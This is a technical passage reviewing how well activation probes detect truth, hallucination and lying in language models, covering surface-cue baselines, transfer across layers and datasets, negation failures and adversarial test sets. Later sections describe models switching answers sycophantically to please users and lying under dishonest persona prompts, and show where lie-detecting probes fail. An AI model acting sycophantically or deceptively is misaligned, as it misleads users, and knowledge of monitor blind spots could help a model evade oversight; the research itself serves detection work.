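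*Judging by the Cover* applies its six features to 13 other benchmarks, with these results among others:

| Dataset | Content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Accurate and hallucinated answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Medical conclusions, some hallucinated | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True and false answers about misconceptions | 0.715 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against evidence | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | Claims to check against evidence | 0.550 |

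Without the length-related features, the AUROC on HaluEval QA falls to 0.544, so length accounts for almost all of the cue. On MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.710, and the other features raise it considerably.

Reusing data also spreads its artefacts. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach 0.971 on those examples. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on word frequencies in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on all of HaluBench. They filtered the dataset before testing their own probes on it.

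Checking for one surface cue provides little evidence about others. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an average AUROC of 0.952 for L2-regularised logistic regression on three models and three datasets. They also measured how well answer length predicts the label and got 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial. They conclude that this rules out length shortcuts. That conclusion is reasonable, but the main cue in TruthfulQA's binary version is negation, which a length check can't detect.

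TurnTrout reports that a length threshold gives 82.6% accuracy on HaluEval's dialogues. On balanced data, that implies an AUROC of at least 0.65. Lee and colleagues report a lower AUROC, so they must have measured length differently or used different texts.

Answer length can also affect the labels when a model generates the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the practice of labelling an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the six words matches, so precision is $1/6$, recall is 1, and the score is $2/7$, or about 0.29. The answer is correct, but the method labels it a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

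With overlap labels, a detector can score well by recognising long answers. The paper reports that simple statistics of answer length matched or beat several established detectors. When a language model judged correctness instead, one detector's AUROC on answers by Mistral-7B fell from 0.852 to 0.584. These detectors aren't trained probes, but training a probe on overlap labels would also favour the use of length. A text-only baseline can detect the length cue. Removing it requires correcting the labels, because balancing the lengths would leave correct answers labelled as false.

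### Building a text-only baseline

To see how much of a probe's score surface cues could explain, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone, using the same training, validation and test splits and the same metric as the probe. Resampling the questions gives a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

Two kinds of baseline are worth fitting. A classifier that uses a handful of features, such as length, negation and hedging, makes it easy to see which cue predicts the label. A TF-IDF classifier can find cues the researcher didn't think of. It uses the frequency of every word and gives less weight to words that are common across the dataset. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends an audit like the one of TruthfulQA as a condition for accepting new datasets, and applies a seven-feature version to replies written at three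 levels of warmth. The seven features predicted a reply's level with 65.6% accuracy, and replies at one end of the scale were longer than those at the other in 79.5% of cases.

The baseline should get all the text that the activation depends on. The activation at the end of an answer also depends on the question, so an answer-only baseline can miss a cue that involves both. Suppose half the questions ask whether a myth is true and half ask whether it is false. "No" is then equally common in true and false answers, but combined with the wording of the question it predicts the label perfectly. A linear classifier of word frequencies would miss this cue even with the question included, unless it had features for combinations of words.

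A stronger text classifier isn't always a better baseline. *Judging by the Cover* cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to choose between TruthfulQA's answers without seeing the question and got 83% accuracy. Such a model may have learned that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs, so it can reject an answer that claims they do. Its score therefore reflects both surface cues and the factual knowledge that the probe is supposed to find.

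### Interpreting the margin

A probe can have information about truth even if it scores only slightly above the baseline. In the two-feature example, a text-only baseline that measured the artefact perfectly would score 84.1%, only 2.7 points below the probe, although truth alone gives 69.1%. A probe that used only truth would score 15 points below the baseline, yet it is the one that works on all three datasets. A strong baseline does, however, remove the reason to attribute the probe's score to truth.

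A large margin over a TF-IDF classifier doesn't prove that a probe relies on more than a surface cue, because the probe may be better at detecting the same cue. The TF-IDF classifier has to learn separately, from only a few hundred examples, that "no", "not" and "nothing" point to true answers. A language model already represents what these words have in common, so a probe can use negation as a single feature and apply it to negations absent from its training data.

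*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a TF-IDF classifier applied to the responses. For Gemma-3-12B, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. The larger margin for Llama shows only that the probes used information in the activations that word frequencies in the response didn't provide. The paper's conclusion that Llama's activations contain at least a little information that isn't recoverable from the text is too strong, because a model computes its activations from its input text.

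Holding a cue constant gives more direct evidence. In the two-feature example, the probe's AUROC is 0.94 on all statements but 0.76 among statements with the same value of the artefact, the same as truth alone would give. With TruthfulQA, one could calculate the AUROC separately for answers with and without negations. This method controls only for cues the researcher has identified, and each additional cue divides the test set into smaller groups.

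The margin between probe and baseline is also more informative on data from a different source, where the cues may have changed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports such a comparison for probes that flag high-stakes conversations. The word-frequency baseline, trained on the training split of the paper's synthetic dataset, did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. What the probe learned therefore generalised better than particular words did, although it could include general features of the subject matter as well as the stakes themselves.

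## Transfer to other topics, wordings and kinds of truth

A test on a different dataset can expose an artefact that a test on a held-out quarter of the same dataset can't. In the two-feature example, the probe that mixed truth with an artefact did better than the truth-only probe on held-out data, but worse on a dataset where the artefact was unrelated to truth.

Good transfer can still come from an artefact if both datasets contain it, as HaluEval QA and HaluBench do with answer length.

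Poor transfer can also have several causes. The probe may rank the new statements correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place. It may use a layer at which the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true. Or the model may represent truth along a different direction in the new data. Much of the disagreement about "universal" truth directions is about which of these causes is responsible.

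### Probes that ignore "not"

The best-known failure concerns negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated versions of the original statements and found that the classifiers did not generalise, even though the negated statements involve the same facts.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements from the cities data could learn a feature that records whether the city and the country belong together, rather than whether the statement is true. This feature would be present in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and absent from "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". It would match truth on every affirmative statement and be reversed on every negated one, so training on affirmative statements alone can't separate it from truth.

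Bürger and colleagues described this with a simple model of the activations. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Then

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a polarity-dependent one. In the cities data, $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the city and country match, so $t_P$ is the direction of the matching feature.

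On affirmative statements, the mean difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$. On negated statements it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A mean-difference probe trained on the affirmative statements therefore separates the negated ones by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer, the probe tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. If the two have equal length, it is at chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks the false ones higher. The probe can therefore get every negation wrong even when the model represents truth properly. Training on affirmative and negated statements together solves this, because the contributions of $t_P$ cancel.

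The balance between the two directions changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the fraction of truth-related variance that each direction explains:

| Layer | Matching direction $t_P$ | General direction $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | the larger of the two |

In layers 4 to 10, their probe for plain city statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones, but its ranking recovered in the middle layers. The formula predicts this pattern only roughly, because they used logistic regression rather than the mean difference.

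Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They also suggest that early probes detect sentence polarity. That can't be quite right for a probe trained on affirmative statements, because they all have the same polarity, so it can't predict the label. A feature for whether the city and country match explains the inversion better.

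A competing explanation is that only some models represent truth consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, for each of the six topics in Bürger and colleagues' data. Success depended on the model:

| Model, with and without instruction tuning | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
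|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (6 of 6 with instruction tuning) |

In the more capable models, it made little difference whether the probe was a logistic regression, a mean difference, a support vector machine or a small neural network. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes.

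However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. They also chose one layer per model using the same ratio as Bürger and colleagues, which gave layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. The choice of layer could therefore explain some of the smaller models' apparent inconsistency. Capability may matter too, because the layer used for the 70B model was at a similar relative depth and transferred better.

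### Choosing a layer that transfers

Choosing a layer by its score on validation data from the training set is risky for the same reason. With the city statements, the AUROCs would be close to 1 from layer 4 onwards and differ only slightly, so someone could easily pick layer 6. The probe at that layer would also score well on the test quarter, but it would rank nearly every pair of negated statements the wrong way round.

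It helps to include a kind of statement in the validation data that is absent from the training data, such as negations. Because the negations then influence the choice of settings, they can't also serve as a test of transfer, and the final test needs another kind of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, chose their layer and type of probe in roughly this way. They trained probes on one kind of truth, tested them on others, and took the settings with the best average AUROC. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this was logistic regression on layer 33 with activations averaged over the reply. Choosing settings this way makes their transfer scores between those kinds of truth slightly optimistic, but it doesn't affect their later tests on lying.

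Comparing probe directions across layers can also give a hint about whether a probe will transfer. For simple city statements, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from different early layers point in different directions, while those from later layers point in much more similar ones. The change happens in the middle layers, about where transfer to negations improves. A researcher with no second dataset could at least avoid layers where the direction is still changing quickly.

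No single layer is right for every task. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on other one-step sums, so a probe trained on city statements was unlikely to work on them at that layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and paired city statements, even though arithmetic and geography share almost no vocabulary.

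Transfer was much worse for tasks with several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them. A probe trained on two-city statements classified those almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones. The five-city activations therefore contained information about the labels that the transferred probe did not use.

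The two-city version has a shortcut, since "exactly 2" is true when both cities are in the country. When the researchers added cities one at a time, performance dropped at three and changed little at four and five. They attribute the drop to the need to count. They acknowledge that statements also get longer as their tasks get harder, but the sudden drop at three cities fits the counting explanation better than a gradual effect of length.

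### Typos, word order and prompts

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of statements without changing the facts. They used ten models and four datasets, including TruthfulQA and the statements of Azaria and Mitchell. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed their labels.

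The researchers used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how closely each version resembled pretraining text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. To check this measure, they took an OLMo model, whose training data are public, and compared perplexity with how often the statements' six-word sequences occurred in those data. The correlation was $-0.69$, so statements with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity.

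The probes got worse as perplexity rose. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with the original wording. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity. For a nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was about $-0.4$ on those statements, $-0.77$ on a set of science questions and $-1.76$ on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope ranged across models from $-0.07$ for Gemma-3-4B to $-1.53$ for Llama-3.1-70B.

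These slopes are hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but if both variables were standardised, the slope would equal the correlation and could not go below $-1$. They show which cases declined more steeply, but not how many points of AUROC were lost. A flat slope can also occur because a probe's AUROC was too low at the start to fall much further. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its AUROC started at only 0.59. The linear probe on Gemma-3-4B had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, as a probe stuck at chance would.

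The researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, so the experiment does not test transfer. A probe trained on clean statements could fail on statements with typos simply because typos move the activations. Since each probe here learned from the altered statements, the decline suggests that true and false statements themselves become harder to separate. However, the researchers chose the layer on the original wording and kept it for the altered versions, so a different layer might have shown a smaller decline.

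Some of the alterations are also drastic. With punctuation after every five characters, the model may fail to identify the words, and then it can't represent whether the statement is true. This is a limitation of the model more than of truthfulness probes. Translation is more relevant to ordinary use, and it lowered the AUROC a lot even though it barely raised perplexity. Machine translation errors could be part of the reason, since a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label.

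The retrained probes had the same AUROC on negated statements as on the originals. Haller and colleagues infer that the representations are robust to negation and that the failure found by Levinstein and Herrmann lies in the trained probe. The inference about the probe is reasonable, but the one about the representations doesn't follow. If the activations recorded only whether the city and country match, a probe retrained on the negated statements could reverse its direction and do just as well. Only a single probe that works on both the original and negated statements would show that the model has combined the fact with the "not".

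The surrounding prompt can matter as much as the statement. Probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on bare city statements performed much worse in some layers when the statements appeared in the "Is the following correct?" prompt described earlier. When the prompt left out its closing word, "Answer", the probe direction was very similar to the one for bare statements. The question alone therefore doesn't explain the change, which may depend on the model having reached the point where it has to reply.

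An instruction can also improve transfer. With prompts that asked for an evaluation, the average AUROC of the one-step arithmetic probe on the simple city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-step probe had transferred only weakly from bare statements, but reached 0.96 with these prompts. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright.") changed the direction less and did not bring the same improvement, so the number of extra words does not explain the effect.

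A change of style can also shift the best threshold for a probe's scores without disrupting their ranking, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found for medical questions.

### Answers that models write

Template statements such as "Paris is in Australia" are also unrealistic, since people rarely need to check them. Servedio and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more plausible statements from tables of facts, and model-specific true and false statements from question-answering data. Their results on two open models partly supported the earlier findings, but generalising to text the models had generated remained difficult. Azaria and Mitchell had a similar problem with sentences generated by OPT-6.7b.

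Bao and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested transfer directly from simple statements to questions and answers. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the affirmative and negated statements of all six topics, then tested them on MMLU and trivia questions. The probes did better than chance on both, and including examples of answered questions in the prompt generally improved their performance.

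With five examples in the prompt, results on MMLU were nearly the same when the last three had wrong answers as when all five were correct. A probe that responded to the overall truthfulness of the text should have given lower scores after three false examples, so this one seems to have responded to the truthfulness of the final answer.

Their probes trained on simple statements even had a generally higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, the reverse of the usual pattern. One possible reason is that MMLU contains many questions the model can't answer. For these, the activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the correct answer, so the labels are effectively noisy. Simple facts provide cleaner training data. If so, a mediocre held-out score on a hard dataset may partly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

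The trivia experiment gives an idea of how useful the transferred probe would be in practice. The model answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, and 64.1% of those were correct. In terms of 1,000 answers, this works out as follows:

| | Probe accepts | Probe rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 514 | 39 | 553 |
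| Wrong answers | 289 | 158 | 447 |

The probe accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Accepted answers were more likely to be correct than answers overall, but more than a third of them were still wrong. A stricter threshold would reject more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

### Training on more than forty datasets

If a probe fails because it has learned the peculiarities of one dataset, training it on many should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tested this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, and the tests covered eight datasets of short answers, summaries and story endings. The table gives average accuracies:

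| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | The eight datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The eight datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | The eight datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus examples from the test dataset | The eight datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

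A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was almost useless on other datasets, possibly because it had learned the surface cues found in TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning the whole language model on TruthfulQA also generalised poorly, with accuracy falling from 79.5% to 56.5%. The narrow training data are therefore a more likely cause than the simplicity of linear probes.

Probes trained on many datasets reached about 70% accuracy on tasks outside their training data, about five points higher than asking the model whether an answer was correct (64.8%). The gap was larger for Mistral-7B, where the mean-difference probe reached 77.1% and asking the model gave 59.1%.

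Logistic regression improved a lot when the training data included examples from the test dataset, while the mean-difference probe barely changed. The mean-difference probe also did slightly better on unseen tasks, and clearly better for Mistral-7B, where logistic regression scored 72.2%. One would expect this if logistic regression relies more on correlations that hold only within a dataset, as in the earlier example with formality.

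The accuracies may understate how well the probes ranked the answers, because the study classifies an answer as correct when $w \cdot h \ge 0$, with no bias term to adjust the threshold for a new dataset.

The datasets may also share an artefact. Many text-generation datasets have only correct answers, so for most of them the researchers asked GPT-4-turbo to write convincing false ones. A probe trained on these datasets could learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style and then do well on any test dataset made the same way. This can't explain all of the results, because the probes also had accuracies of 70.7% and 73.1% on Story Cloze, which comes with its own wrong answers. But a "correct" answer in Story Cloze is a sensible ending to a short story, which is not quite the same as a true statement.

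### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues separated kinds of truth more deliberately, collecting statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within fiction, along with moral judgements about short descriptions of actions. The first four groups have about 1,200 statements each. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true ones, then made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting something incorrect. For example, "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly".

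In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the others. This is stronger evidence that the probes track truth than transfer from one set of cities to another, but the datasets may share a surface cue. If the original statements are mostly affirmative and some of the false ones contain "not", negation will predict falsehood in all four generated groups. The other ways of making statements false weaken this cue without removing it. Transfer to moral judgements is more convincing, because the model replies either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the action determines which is right.

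The probes did badly on two new datasets of lies, with AUROCs of around 0.55. One dataset tested sycophancy. The researchers first asked the model a science or mathematics question without pressure and treated its answer as its belief. They then repeated the question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

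The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement. Probes trained on this dataset had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples, so the activations do differ between the two cases, but the difference may not be one of honesty. A probe could instead detect, for instance, that the user's suggestion conflicts with the model's own answer.

The poor transfer to sycophancy also has more than one possible explanation. One is that the questions can require several steps, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts do badly on such tasks even when nobody is lying. Wrong beliefs don't explain the poor transfer, because the results were essentially the same when the data included only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

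In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers labelled true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects, so the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that tracked only literal truth should have had an AUROC close to 0. The AUROC was 0.55, so the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations consistently. Probes trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A value below 0.5 is unsurprising with reversed labels, so this result is partly due to how the researchers defined lying.

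### What joint training recovers

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on separate datasets fail to transfer. This is correct under their definition, which is based on how a direction performs, but a direction can meet that definition without the datasets having any feature in common.

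Suppose that in one dataset the first coordinate of the activations is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, that in another dataset the second coordinate takes these values instead, and that all other coordinates are 0. A probe trained on the first dataset has the direction $(1,0)$ and gives every statement in the second the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on both has the direction $(1,1)$, the sum of two unrelated directions, and classifies every statement in both correctly. On a third dataset, where only a third coordinate distinguishes true statements from false ones, its AUROC would again be 0.5.

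Ying and colleagues also suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Leaving an entire kind of data out of training can test this. The 2024 study with 41 training datasets did so and reached 70% accuracy. This is lower than the scores from joint training, but it is better evidence of something shared across kinds of data.

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another. They first removed directions that worked in all domains, then those shared by several. Probes trained on what remained were still highly accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. They also erased everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to certain domains.

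They interpret this as a spectrum in which general, partly shared and specific truth directions coexist. This would explain why some papers find a universal truth direction and others find several unrelated ones. It also means a probe can score very well on held-out data while using a direction that is useless elsewhere.

A truth direction specific to one domain looks the same as an artefact of one dataset, because both predict the labels there and nowhere else. If Gemini-3-Pro tended to word false definitions in a characteristic way, this procedure would wrongly identify a direction for that wording as one for definitional truth. A second dataset of definitions, from a different source, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

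### Predicting transfer from the directions

Comparing two probe directions by their angle is a poor way to predict transfer. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones. Across pairs of datasets, Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variance in transfer AUROC. A modified version explained 98%:

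$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements.

For example, two probes with weights $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$ have a cosine similarity of $-0.98$, so they point in almost opposite directions. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the test data, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The large weights on the second coordinate then have little effect, so the two probes' scores have a correlation of $+0.98$ and rank the statements in nearly the same order.

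The activations in the study had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100, so they hardly varied along most directions. A weak L2 penalty lets a probe put weight on those directions. Two probes can then be nearly orthogonal even though one would transfer well to the other's data.

The 98% is less surprising if the formula is understood as a correlation. If probe B classifies the test dataset almost perfectly and probe A's scores closely follow probe B's, A must do well too. The calculation also needs a probe fitted on labelled data from the test dataset, and anyone with those labels can measure the transfer directly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting whether it will work on unlabelled data.

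For some models, another of their findings depended on the regularisation strength. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in the chat models trained from them. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. They suggest that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. For two Qwen models, the same difference between base and chat versions in how closely the probe directions aligned appeared only when they raised the regularisation strength from $10^{-4}$ to 1.

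### Whether the results conflict

The optimistic and pessimistic papers disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they changed different things and measured success differently:

| Study | What changed in the new data | New probe for the new data? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* | Task | No | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
| Bao and colleagues | Negation, logical form, questions and answers | No | AUROC, with above 0.5 counted as success |
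| Haller and colleagues | Spelling, word order, language | Yes | Slope of AUROC against perplexity |
| Poulis and colleagues | Negation, number of steps, prompt | No | AUROC at each layer |
| Ying and colleagues | Kind of truth, kind of lying | No, apart from joint training | AUROC |

Bao and colleagues report that probes for simple statements also work on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" for half of the topics. Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer to pairs of facts joined by "and", but their probes began to fail on counting and multi-step arithmetic. Bao and colleagues did not test those as separate tasks, so both results could hold for the same probe. The results are encouraging for checking short factual answers, but not for monitoring a model's calculations.

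Researchers disagree more seriously about what failure means. Haller and colleagues attribute it to the model's representations, Levinstein and Herrmann's result is about trained probes, and Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction can exist even when every pairwise transfer fails. A researcher whose probe fails on new data can often find out which explanation applies. An AUROC well above 0.5 with poor accuracy means the threshold needs to change. An AUROC near 0 means the probe has found something systematically opposed to the new labels, as with negation. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the next step is to try other layers and then fit a new probe on the new data. If the new probe does well, the activations contain a usable signal that the old direction missed. If it doesn't, there may be no linear signal.

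Successful transfer is harder to explain. Success on another dataset rules out artefacts that the new dataset doesn't share with the training data, so transfer from sums to cities is stronger evidence that a probe detects truth than transfer between two datasets whose false answers GPT-4-turbo wrote. But a probe that detects some other feature would transfer just as well if that feature accompanied truth in all the datasets.

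## Test data that set truth against a rival feature

Researchers can test whether a probe detects truth or a feature that usually accompanies it by building test data in which the two disagree, for example by making the true answers less likely as text than the false ones. A probe that detects likelihood will then rank the false answers higher.

If the rival feature always has the opposite label to truth, the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the rival add up to 1, because any pair of answers ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.9 for the rival. An AUROC of 0.1 is more informative than one of 0.5, which a probe can also get from activations that contain nothing useful.

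A probe can also respond to both features. In the earlier two-feature example, the gap between the classes was twice as large for the artefact as for truth. A probe that gives truth three times the weight of the artefact has an AUROC of 0.87 when the two agree and 0.59 when they are opposed, whereas a probe that used only truth would have 0.76 in both cases. An AUROC above 0.5 on opposed data therefore doesn't show that the probe ignores the artefact, and the size of the drop between agreeing and opposed data matters too.

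### Likelihood and negated statements

Likelihood is an obvious rival because it correlates strongly with truth in the cities and translation data, but negating the statements reverses the correlation. A model tends to give "China" a high probability after "The city of Beijing is not in" because it associates the two names, so the false statement usually gets a higher probability than a true one that names another country. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation between truth and log-probability of −0.63 on the negated city statements and −0.89 on the negated translations.

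Many truth probes still work on these negated statements, so likelihood can't be all they detect. Failure is harder to interpret. A true negated statement pairs a city with the wrong country, so a probe that fails could be detecting whether the two match rather than how likely the statement is. These statements also can't separate truth from common opinion, since nearly everyone who knows of Beijing agrees that it is in China.

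### False answers from fifteen personas

Von Klinski and colleagues collected false answers by giving models a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model with this prompt answers that the government obviously faked it. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it answers that the evidence confirms the landing was real.

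Of these 15 personas, five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five are from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*; and five are from history, such as a medieval physician. The researchers kept 1,486 questions on which every persona answer was clearly false and every assistant answer was correct. Two answers per question from each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) make 8,916 responses. An automatic judge filtered the answers, and the first author then checked them by hand.

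The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. When each answer appeared under the prompt that produced it, most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama.

The system prompt alone predicts the label in that test, so a second test used the persona prompt for both the true and the false answer. The score of the probe from *Did you lie?*, which reads the model's reply to a follow-up question about lying, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of a probe trained on city and translation statements in chat format fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

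Pasting alone doesn't explain the failures. A pasted answer may be unnatural and could confuse a probe whatever the prompt, so the researchers placed both answers under the assistant prompt as a control. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached 0.991, and seven of the nine earlier versions did better than under the persona prompt.

The persona prompt sets truth against several rival features at once. The true answer is less likely, contradicts the persona's beliefs, and violates the instruction to play the part. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these rival features.

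### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

The likelihood test is a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. Sixteen rounds, nearly all with false answers, come before the question that the probe scores. After these rounds, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every pair. However, the correct answer is written next to each question, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches that text.

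The persona-belief test uses a system prompt that introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that her reply may agree or disagree with this belief. The true reply gives 42 and the false one gives 13, so a probe that detects agreement with Nora's belief ranks the false reply higher.

The compliance test sets a correct answer against a formatting instruction. For example, one prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't predict the label.

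The table shows AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe identified by its training data.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
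| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
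| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements and conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on compliance. That probe may not be a real exception, because its sign is unreliable. It scored 0.655 and 0.643 on two of the four remaining tests but 0.196 and 0.000 on the other two, and reversing its sign would give 0.044 on compliance. With 200 true and 200 false answers, the standard error around chance is about 0.03, so even 0.393 is clearly below 0.5.

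Von Klinski and colleagues attribute these failures to correlations in the training data, where the true answer usually also follows the instructions. This makes sense for probes trained on instructions to be honest. It is less obvious why the probe trained on bare statements scored 0.070, since those statements contain no instructions. The model may represent different kinds of error in similar ways, so that a direction learned from false statements also responds to wrong brackets.

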